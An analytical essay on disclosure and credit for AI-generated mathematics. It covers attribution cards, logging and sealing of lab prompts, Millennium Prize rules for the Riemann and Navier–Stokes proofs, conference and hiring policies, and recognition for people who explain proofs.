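A link to the raw prompts and outputs follows. Only Lee and Seo signed the paper, but the card shows that the AI supplied the main ideas for the extension and people supplied the finished proof. For results at Levels C and A, the researchers suggest that everyone publish at least the most important raw prompts and outputs.

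The cards simplify the work they describe. Elsewhere in the same paper, Feng and colleagues say that one of the collaborations was "too messy to replicate exactly", yet its card has only five entries. Such simplification is acceptable in a summary if readers can check it against the full record, as they can here.

Such records also guard against exaggeration. Feng and colleagues observe that AI companies have an incentive to overstate what their systems did, and that mathematicians now have one too, because a paper gets more attention if AI played a large part in it. In February, mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research problems, to test AI. Aletheia received the problem statements unaltered, and most of the experts consulted judged six of its answers correct. An internal OpenAI model solved five, but Feng and colleagues report that OpenAI admitted to human guidance without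 disclosing what it was. Feng and colleagues work for a competitor, so they have a reason to mention this. Still, nobody can compare how autonomous the two systems were without a record of that guidance.

*The Agentic Researcher* (2026) has a different scale, with five levels from no AI to fully autonomous research. At the "collaborator" level, for instance, a person describes a task, an AI agent carries it out and improves on its first attempt, and the person reviews the result before assigning the next task. The levels describe how people organised the work, and a single project can involve several. The scale helps readers who want to copy the method, but it does not show who had the key idea.

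### Public lists and journal forms

Mathematicians outside the labs have also kept records. According to Quanta Magazine, Thomas Bloom launched his website of Erdős problems in early 2023, mainly for his own use, with code ChatGPT wrote. After OpenAI's mistaken announcement about the site in October 2025, Terence Tao started a public list of AI contributions to the problems, and volunteers help maintain it as a wiki on GitHub.

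The list separates solutions that AI largely generated alone from joint work with people, literature searches, and formalizations of known proofs. It also includes earlier solutions from the literature, so contributors can downgrade an entry months later, as when people noticed that problem 397 closely resembled an olympiad selection question. The list cannot be used to calculate a success rate because it relies on people reporting their attempts, and they are less likely to report failures.

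The research group Epoch AI (2026) has a smaller list with fuller records, which it can keep because it runs the tests itself. In August it chose 68 open Erdős problems as a test for AI models, and 17 have since been solved, either in its own runs or by others. For solutions from its own runs, it gives the model and the date, with links to the Lean proof and a full transcript where these are public. The transcript includes the model's reasoning and the code it ran. None of the models Epoch AI had tested by late October had a published training cutoff later than June, so none should have learned the solutions in training.

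Journals ask for much less. Elsevier, which publishes *Advances in Mathematics*, supplies a standard statement in which authors name the tool, say why they used it, and confirm that they reviewed the content and take responsibility for it. Someone who used a model to correct grammar and someone who used it to produce the whole proof could both complete this statement with one short phrase. arXiv requires authors to report significant use of AI but does not specify a format. No leading mathematics journal appears to have adopted anything like DeepMind's card.

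### A card for the Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's account of its Navier–Stokes run has enough detail to fill in much of a card, but it does not include the exact wording of the prompts.

| Entry | What OpenAI has disclosed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Human query | Staff gave the four official statements to separate groups of agents | The wording, and any hints in it |
| AI system | An internal model, which staff replaced with a further trained version during the run | Its name, its training data and the time of the change |
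| AI output | Nearly 100 agents solved the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours | The agents' messages and drafts |
| Human query | Staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution | The prompts, and when staff sent them |
| Human query | Staff used Codex to combine each group's most useful insights and passed them on | Which insights, and who approved them |
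| AI output | A group of about 10,000 agents reached a proof | Most of the 2.7 million messages behind it |
| AI output | GPT-6 Astra formalized the proof in 17 hours | Little, since the Lean files are public |
| Link to raw prompts and outputs | The finished paper and Lean files | The prompts |

The account also omits who turned the agents' proof into a paper. The only figure OpenAI's executives gave reporters for the cost of solving the problem was "millions of dollars", according to Mills.

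The proof's autonomy level depends on the unpublished prompts. OpenAI says that its follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results. If people managed the search without contributing any mathematics, the proof belongs at Level A, but a single essential hint in one of those prompts would move it to Level C. The proof's significance is easier to judge. A solution to a Millennium problem seems a clear candidate for Level 4, though specialists would have to confirm it.

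Even a complete card has no place for earlier human work. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa would appear on this card only if someone had put their papers into a prompt, so a paper with a card still needs a proper list of references.

### Woit's proposal and what the labs have released

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Peter Woit argued in *A Modest Proposal* that mathematicians should adopt a version of the ethical standards of experimental science. Anyone who used AI agents would have to publish a detailed explanation of how they used them along with the proof. He wanted OpenAI to provide the missing information about which agents and training data it had used, what prompts it had given and when.

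Woit thought such disclosure would let other mathematicians adopt the same methods. It would also help settle priority, although he expected training data to make that difficult. And it would help editors decide what to publish, because they could treat a result that came from typing "solve problem X" differently from one that required original human work.

Some of Woit's readers objected that nobody could repeat the run without OpenAI's model, or that a Lean proof was already easier to check than most mathematics. One pointed out that nobody expects a person to make a sudden inspiration reproducible. Woit replied that mathematicians needed the explanation to understand the new tools and decide how to respond to them, not to reproduce the run. The comparison with human inspiration is also weaker than it looks, because a person who has a sudden idea has no record of it to publish, whereas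 a lab's prompts already exist as text.

Later that month, other mathematicians turned similar demands into a list. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, or AGMAI, has nine members, including Gowers. It formed after OpenAI responded to the Fields medallists' declaration, which Tao (2026) had announced on 11 September, by approaching some of them about an advisory board. On 29 September, in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, the group recommended that labs publish the following with each result:

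- the name of the model;
- the prompts;
- the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it generates as it works), at least in summary;
- the time taken and the estimated cost of computing.

A lab should also explain how it came to use AI on each problem. If it releases many results together, it should say how it chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty its model failed to solve. The list does not include training data, the hardest item in Woit's proposal.

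OpenAI's October release, a week later, met some of these requests. OpenAI disclosed roughly how many problems the model had tried and how much computing an average result had needed. But it published the prompts for only ten proofs, and it used its own GitHub repository, although the group had recommended repositories that no lab controls. The group had also asked labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. The Association for Human Mathematics, in a statement by its communications group (AHM 2026), accused OpenAI of ignoring this central point.

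OpenAI had earlier accepted part of the principle. It released its ten August results with a statement on "responsibility to the mathematical community". Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* reports that OpenAI acknowledged concerns about attribution and accountability in that statement. In July, OpenAI had published the full prompt for its cycle double cover proof, which it did not do for Navier–Stokes.

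Anthropic's record is similarly uneven. Its Claude-written companion volume on the two-thirds result is weaker evidence than the session logs would be, but far more informative than the four-page note announcing the Riemann proof. One of Woit's readers had already complained in September that Alpöge provided no prompts or transcripts for several earlier results, including his solution of the Jacobian conjecture.

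Google DeepMind published Aletheia's design, prompts and outputs, along with figures for its failures, but it has been slower to share details of other systems. *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) reports that the mathematician Jim Portegies is concerned that companies keep key details private. DeepMind, for example, published the methods behind its theorem-proving system AlphaProof more than a year after announcing what the system could do. In December it announced its Cohen–Lenstra proof before releasing the Lean files.

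None of the three labs has released its models' training data. In these examples, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed less about their most famous proofs than about some lesser-known ones, although people most want credit for the famous ones.

### Secrecy, privacy and the size of the logs

Commercial secrecy is a better reason to withhold training data and agents' complete reasoning than to withhold the prompts staff typed. A lab can reasonably object that disclosing its prompts and its agents' reasoning would help competitors copy its methods or train their own models on the logs. But OpenAI says it offered to show Alpöge and Buckmaster all the prompts from the Navier–Stokes run, even though Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Although showing prompts to two people is less risky than publishing them, the offer suggests that these prompts were not among OpenAI's most valuable secrets. DeepMind published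 Aletheia's prompts without revealing how it had trained Gemini. If a prompt contains a valuable technique, the lab could publish it after a delay.

User privacy is also a weak reason to withhold prompts that a lab's own staff wrote. It matters more for training data, which may include other people's unpublished work. OpenAI could not rule out that Alpöge and Buckmaster's drafts had helped its models. Checking this would require searching stored conversations from many customers, and a few examiners bound by confidentiality should do that search.

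The amount of material is a harder problem. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 3,000 working years to read the 130 billion tokens from the Navier–Stokes run. A random sample would not solve this. If one message out of 2.7 million contained a decisive hint, an examiner who read 3,000 would have about a 1 in 900 chance of finding it.

However, a hint from OpenAI's staff would have to reach the agents through something the staff wrote or passed on, and there must be far fewer of those messages than of the agents' own. A lab could publish all of its staff's messages, including the summaries they made with Codex, and let examiners use another model to search the agents' messages for details such as the first mention of a smooth force or of Martínez-Zoroa.

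Even accurate logs can mislead if a lab chooses which ones to release. It could publish the ten runs that needed the least help, or quietly delete an embarrassing prompt. Sealed records would make the deletion detectable. The lab would compute a hash of its log every hour and include the previous hash each time:

```
seal₁ = hash(log for hour 1)
seal₂ = hash(seal₁ + log for hour 2)
seal₃ = hash(seal₂ + log for hour 3)
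```

It would publish each seal immediately but keep the logs private. If someone later altered the first hour's log, it would no longer match the first seal or any later one. The Navier–Stokes search would have needed about 88 seals, each a short string. An examiner could then have established exactly when OpenAI's staff moved agents to the problem, and whether that was before or after Buckmaster's email of 3 September.

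A seal cannot prove that a log was complete when it was sealed. Staff could discuss an idea by phone before typing it, or seal 20 runs and open only the one that looks most autonomous. To prevent this selective disclosure, a lab would have to register every run when it starts. Naming the problem would alert competitors, so the lab could instead register a hash of the problem statement combined with a random string, which would stop anyone from identifying the problem by hashing guesses.

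To detect unrecorded conversations, inspectors would need to be able to question staff as well as read the files. AGMAI is a possible model for such a group. *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) explains that AGMAI's members are not paid by the labs and have accepted no limits on what they say in public, apart from confidentiality. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton gives them technical support. But AGMAI only gives advice, and inspectors would also need the right to choose which files to open and to say publicly if a lab refused.

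Labs may decline to disclose this. One of Woit's readers argued that mathematicians have no leverage, since even a complete academic boycott would barely reduce the companies' income. Journals could refuse papers that lack a proper disclosure, but that would have little effect on a lab that publishes its best-known proofs on its own website.

Journals have more influence over individual mathematicians, who also need a reason to be honest. Alfes and colleagues warn that blanket bans on AI could push its use into opaque settings. A disclosure rule could have the same effect if hiring committees gave no credit for work at Level A, because mathematicians who had relied on a model would then benefit from claiming that it had only checked the grammar.

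## Prizes, jobs and credit for explaining a proof

Nobody can own a theorem, so a mathematician who proves one shares it and receives credit in return. That credit helps the mathematician get a job, and later tenure, grants and good students. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote that a scientist's only lasting property in a discovery is other people's recognition of the scientist's part in it. Money has usually mattered less. Erdős offered cash for solutions to his favourite problems, and some winners framed the cheque instead of cashing it.

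Universities give jobs to mathematicians credited with hard theorems because a proof is also evidence about the person who found it. That person probably knows the subject well, can judge other people's work and will go on to prove more. An AI-generated proof is weaker evidence of all this, even when the theorem is just as important.

### The rules for a Millennium prize

Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which its board approved in 2018, the institute may award a prize only if:

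1. a "Qualifying Outlet" has published the solution;
2. at least two years have passed since then;
3. mathematicians around the world generally accept it;
4. it answers the questions in the official description of the problem.

A qualifying outlet is normally a refereed mathematics journal with a worldwide reputation. It must have named editors, a published reviewing process and a listing in MathSciNet, a database of mathematical publications. The institute can relax these requirements if its chosen experts advise that a published solution is probably correct. To judge general acceptance, it may look at what independent researchers have written about the solution, how often it is discussed at conferences and which awards it has won. A committee of at least three people then examines any solution the institute thinks deserves detailed consideration.

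The institute can give the money to one person, divide it among several solvers or their heirs, or withhold it. If a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, the institute may mention them in the citation or recommend including their authors in the award. If it cannot decide who deserves the credit, it may give no prize, and it then has to wait two years after any new information appears before reconsidering. It keeps its deliberations private for 50 years and does not have to explain its decision.

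Only one of the seven prizes has gone through this process. Grigori Perelman put his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010 (Naru News, *What are the Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). He had never sent the proof to a journal, so the institute had already shown some flexibility about publication. Perelman refused the money, partly because he thought Richard Hamilton, who had developed the method behind the proof, had contributed no less than he had. The institute could have included Hamilton but chose Perelman alone.

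### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code and a short statement that he had discovered the proof "working with Claude". According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, he put the proof's length at more than 250,000 pages. The code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same prediction about a larger family of functions. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, reports that the organisations behind Lean confirmed the proof the next day. Other mathematicians checked it independently with several programs, in case one had a bug.

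By early December, the two Millennium problems solved in 2026 stood as follows:

| Condition | Riemann hypothesis | Navier–Stokes problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying publication | None: code and a four-page note | None: specialists still cited OpenAI's manuscript in November |
| Two-year wait | Has not started | Has not started |
| General acceptance | Lean confirms the proof, but people do not yet understand it | Specialists are building on the result |
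| Answer to the official problem | Yes | Yes, by proving statements C and D |

Publication is an obstacle because no journal could review the Riemann code in the usual way. A reviewer reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 working days. A journal could instead review a readable account of the proof, if someone can write one. The institute could also relax its conditions, since the Lean check gives experts a strong reason to advise that the proof is correct. The two-year wait starts with the qualifying publication, so if a journal published an account in June 2028, the institute could not award the prize before June 2030.

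Acceptance may take longer. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), posted on 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance but expected an arduous journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". The word "understanding" does not appear in the rules, but the institute is entitled to interpret general acceptance, and it argues that broad acceptance comes from understanding. That was a safe assumption when mathematicians had to understand a proof to check it. Almost everyone can now accept that the Riemann hypothesis is true without knowing why, so the institute has to choose whether to wait for acceptance or understanding, and it has chosen understanding.

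The institute has not chosen a recipient. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from a "pre-AI era" and that conversations are continuing, adding, "We haven't decided" (quoted in Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). The December update sounds more confident. It concedes that formal verification was much less developed when the institute wrote the rules, but maintains that their principles are still valid. Neither statement settles whether someone who directed a model counts as a solver.

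Under the rules, "any person" may be eligible, with a few exceptions, mainly for people connected to the institute. The word "person" excludes Claude. Alpöge is the obvious candidate. Anthropic is less likely. Delaware law, which governs the rules, generally counts companies as persons, but the rules' reference to solvers' heirs suggests that the drafters had individuals in mind.

Deciding how to credit earlier work could be harder while specialists cannot follow the argument. If they never understand it, the institute could accept that the hypothesis is true and still withhold the prize because it cannot attribute the solution.

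### OpenAI and the Navier–Stokes prize

OpenAI has said it will not claim the Navier–Stokes prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treats this as the clearest available sign of how the company rates its result against the prize criteria, and points to the outside force in the solution. This inference is weak because the official problem description allows a smooth force. Scientific American accepts that OpenAI solved the problem as written but expects some mathematicians to see the force as a loophole.

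The institute has a rule for loopholes in other problems. If a counterexample refutes only the exact wording of a conjecture, and the problem survives in a revised form, the institute may give the author a small award from separate funds. This rule does not cover Navier–Stokes, for which a proof in either direction can count as a solution, so the institute would have to choose between awarding the full prize and awarding nothing.

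OpenAI may have had other reasons to decline the prize. It is worth less than a sixth of the $6.5 million that the successful search would have cost at public rates, and accepting it would have prolonged the dispute over credit. Declining has little formal effect, because the Clay Mathematics Institute does not accept submissions, so nobody can claim a prize. The institute could still consider OpenAI's proof on its own initiative.

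theHigherGeometer imagined the money going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa instead, since their programme led to the result and an AI cannot receive it. The rules allow the institute to recommend "the inclusion" of earlier authors in an award, which most naturally means that they would share it with a solver. Giving them all of it would stretch the wording, though the institute alone interprets its rules. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem in September as "apparently" settled and the process as "deliberately unhurried".

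### Conference papers and hiring

Prize committees can wait for years, but conferences and universities have to decide every year. In theoretical computer science, a paper at a leading conference counts for at least as much as a journal article in job applications. One such conference, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

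Nobody may submit more than five papers to STOC 2027. The submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each must come with a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

The two previous conferences received about 800 submissions each. In November the public list for 2027 had 1,665. If every paper needs three reviews, the total rises from about 2,400 to 5,000. If the conference accepted 200 papers in either case, the acceptance rate would fall from 25% to 12%. (Both calculations are illustrations and do not use STOC's own figures for reviews or acceptances.)

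A limit of five papers per person could not have prevented this increase, because 333 people submitting five each could produce it. The limit mainly stops one person with a good model from submitting 50. Publishing authors' names gives them a reason to check their work, since colleagues can see who submitted a careless paper. But publishing names deters established researchers more than people with no reputation to lose, and it could lead reviewers to favour names they know.

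The videos address the committee's concern most directly, because an author who can't explain the main idea will struggle to hide that for long on camera. However, an author could read out a script that a model wrote, and viewers can't ask questions during a recording.

In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) discusses the problem of assessing researchers. A group of theory faculty has proposed that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. A committee could then study each recent work properly, and a candidate would gain nothing from producing 30. The German Research Foundation limited the publication lists in its grant applications for similar reasons in 2010.

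Suppose Ravi applies for a job and submits his account of the lab's proof. The committee could ask him which assumption the argument needs most, what goes wrong without it, and whether Ines's method would still work for surfaces. Ravi did not find the original proof, but if he can answer these questions, he knows more about it than Omar, who only typed in the conjecture. If Omar has since studied the proof and can answer them too, the committee should give him credit for that knowledge.

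The cut-off date favours established candidates. Someone with 15 papers from before July 2026 can still show all of them, while someone who starts a doctorate now can never show more than three. Committees would have to avoid treating the longer list as proof of greater ability. Interviews also favour people who think quickly and speak the committee's language fluently, but an hour of questions is still better evidence of understanding than a list of theorems that a model might have proved.

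### The people who explain AI-generated proofs

Yates suggests that producing mathematics may no longer be a significant bottleneck if AI can generate huge numbers of proofs. Understanding those proofs could be one. On 23 August Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which means that calculus with complex numbers can be done consistently on it. Mathematicians have long known how to do this on an ordinary sphere, but had repeatedly failed to settle the question in six dimensions. He also released a nearly 100-page paper, written with Claude, which Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University described to Quanta Magazine as "so poorly written". If Abouzaid, a specialist in geometry and topology, finds the paper hard to read, someone will have to do a lot of work before other mathematicians can use its ideas.

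Whoever explains a proof may get little credit for it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis argues that mathematicians reward theorems and undervalue explanation. His own theorem is a small example, because nobody had much reason to write it up after he announced it. Alpöge's Riemann announcement could have the same effect on a larger scale. He already has the credit for the theorem, and someone who spends three years turning the proof's 17 million lines into a readable book will not have proved anything new.

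William Thurston, a Fields medallist, gave a similar warning in 1994. In the 1970s he had proved so many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, that other mathematicians began to leave the subject. He thought they left partly because he had published results without explaining the background people needed to think about them. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into sharing his way of thinking, and other people proved many of the theorems.

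Thurston was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had proposed in 1993 that mathematicians who announce results without rigorous proofs should leave a major share of the credit to whoever supplies the proofs. (Jaffe was president of the Clay Mathematics Institute when it created the Millennium prizes.) The Riemann hypothesis has a rigorous proof that mathematicians do not yet understand. Jaffe and Quinn's reasoning would support reserving a share of the credit for the people who explain it, since they too supply what the announcement left out.

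The institute's rules allow a prize to be shared with people whose work came before the solution, but do not mention those who explain it afterwards. The omission is awkward because the institute is waiting for people to understand the proof. Alpöge can't receive the money until others have explained it, and the people who do so have no claim to any of it.

Something similar happened with the Poincaré conjecture. Perelman's papers were brief, and several pairs of mathematicians spent years filling in the details. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott posted notes as they went, and John Morgan and Gang Tian wrote a book that the institute helped to publish. None of the four shared the prize. Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu called their version "A Complete Proof" in 2006, then changed the title to credit Hamilton and Perelman and apologised for using an argument of Kleiner and Lott's without attribution.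 The New Yorker reported that one mathematician at a press conference in Beijing that year gave Hamilton over 50% of the credit, Perelman about 25% and Chinese mathematicians about 30%, which adds up to more than 100%.

Mathematicians have a better custom for simplified proofs. In 1980 Donald Newman found a short proof of the prime number theorem that many courses now teach. Mathematicians call it Newman's proof but still credit the theorem to Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin. The same custom would suit the race to simplify OpenAI's proof about Landau–Siegel zeros, which Quanta Magazine reported in November. Mathematicians would still credit the theorem to OpenAI's system and would name each clearer proof after the people who produced it.

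Ben Green's version fits this custom less easily, because calling it "Green's proof" would give him more credit than he wants. But he kept questioning the model until he had an argument worth reading, and he recognised that it was worth reading. A committee could reward that judgement without claiming that he invented the proof. The credit would matter more to Kevin Barreto, who is still an undergraduate and could use his three-page version to show a future supervisor what he can do.

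Length is a poor basis for rewards, though. A proof may be short because its author found a better idea or moved the difficult part into a citation. If committees began to reward short proofs, people would ask models to compress them, and some of the results would be harder to read than the originals. It would be better to look at what readers can do afterwards, such as adapting the argument to a new problem or explaining why an obvious shortcut fails, although this takes years to find out.

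AI can also explain proofs, as Bryce Kerr's habit of questioning a model shows. This reduces the need for a written account, since each reader can get an explanation suited to what they already know. But other people can cite and correct a published account, unlike a private conversation, and can ask the person who wrote it to defend it in a seminar.

### Why the first proof still deserves credit

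A proof can be useful before anyone understands it. Yates notes that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that depended on the Riemann hypothesis, and all of those are now unconditional. Results that assumed the generalised version gain in the same way. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller gave a fast method of testing whether a number n is prime, which was certain to be right only if the generalised hypothesis was true. Eric Bach later showed that, on the same assumption, it was enough to run the test with each whole number from 2 up to:

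```
2(ln n)²
```

For a 100-digit number, that is about 106,000 runs, which a computer can do easily. Other methods could already identify primes with certainty, but the Lean check gave Miller's test that guarantee without anyone having to read the code, which explanations of a conjecture could never have done.

Theorems are also easier to judge fairly than explanations. Reviewers often disagree about whether an explanation is illuminating, and may prefer one that resembles how they already think, whereas Lean checks a proof the same way whoever submits it. Being able to judge theorems fairly has helped outsiders. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. He became famous within weeks and was made a professor within a year. A system that rewarded only the clearest account might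 have overlooked him, because James Maynard soon found a simpler method that gave a stronger result and contributed to his Fields Medal in 2022.

AI weakens this argument but does not defeat it. A correct Lean file no longer shows that an unknown mathematician is talented, because a model may have written it, so an outsider would also have to explain the proof. But the theorem would still give a committee good reason to invite them.

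The case for paying for first proofs is weaker. The labs have spent far more on famous problems than the prizes are worth, so another million dollars is unlikely to change what they attempt. The same money could make a real difference to someone deciding whether to spend three years on the Riemann code. Rewards for exposition are much smaller. The American Mathematical Society's Steele Prize for Mathematical Exposition has traditionally paid $5,000, one two-hundredth of a Millennium prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute could support explainers from its other funds, as it did for the Poincaré conjecture, without first deciding whether Alpöge should receive the prize.
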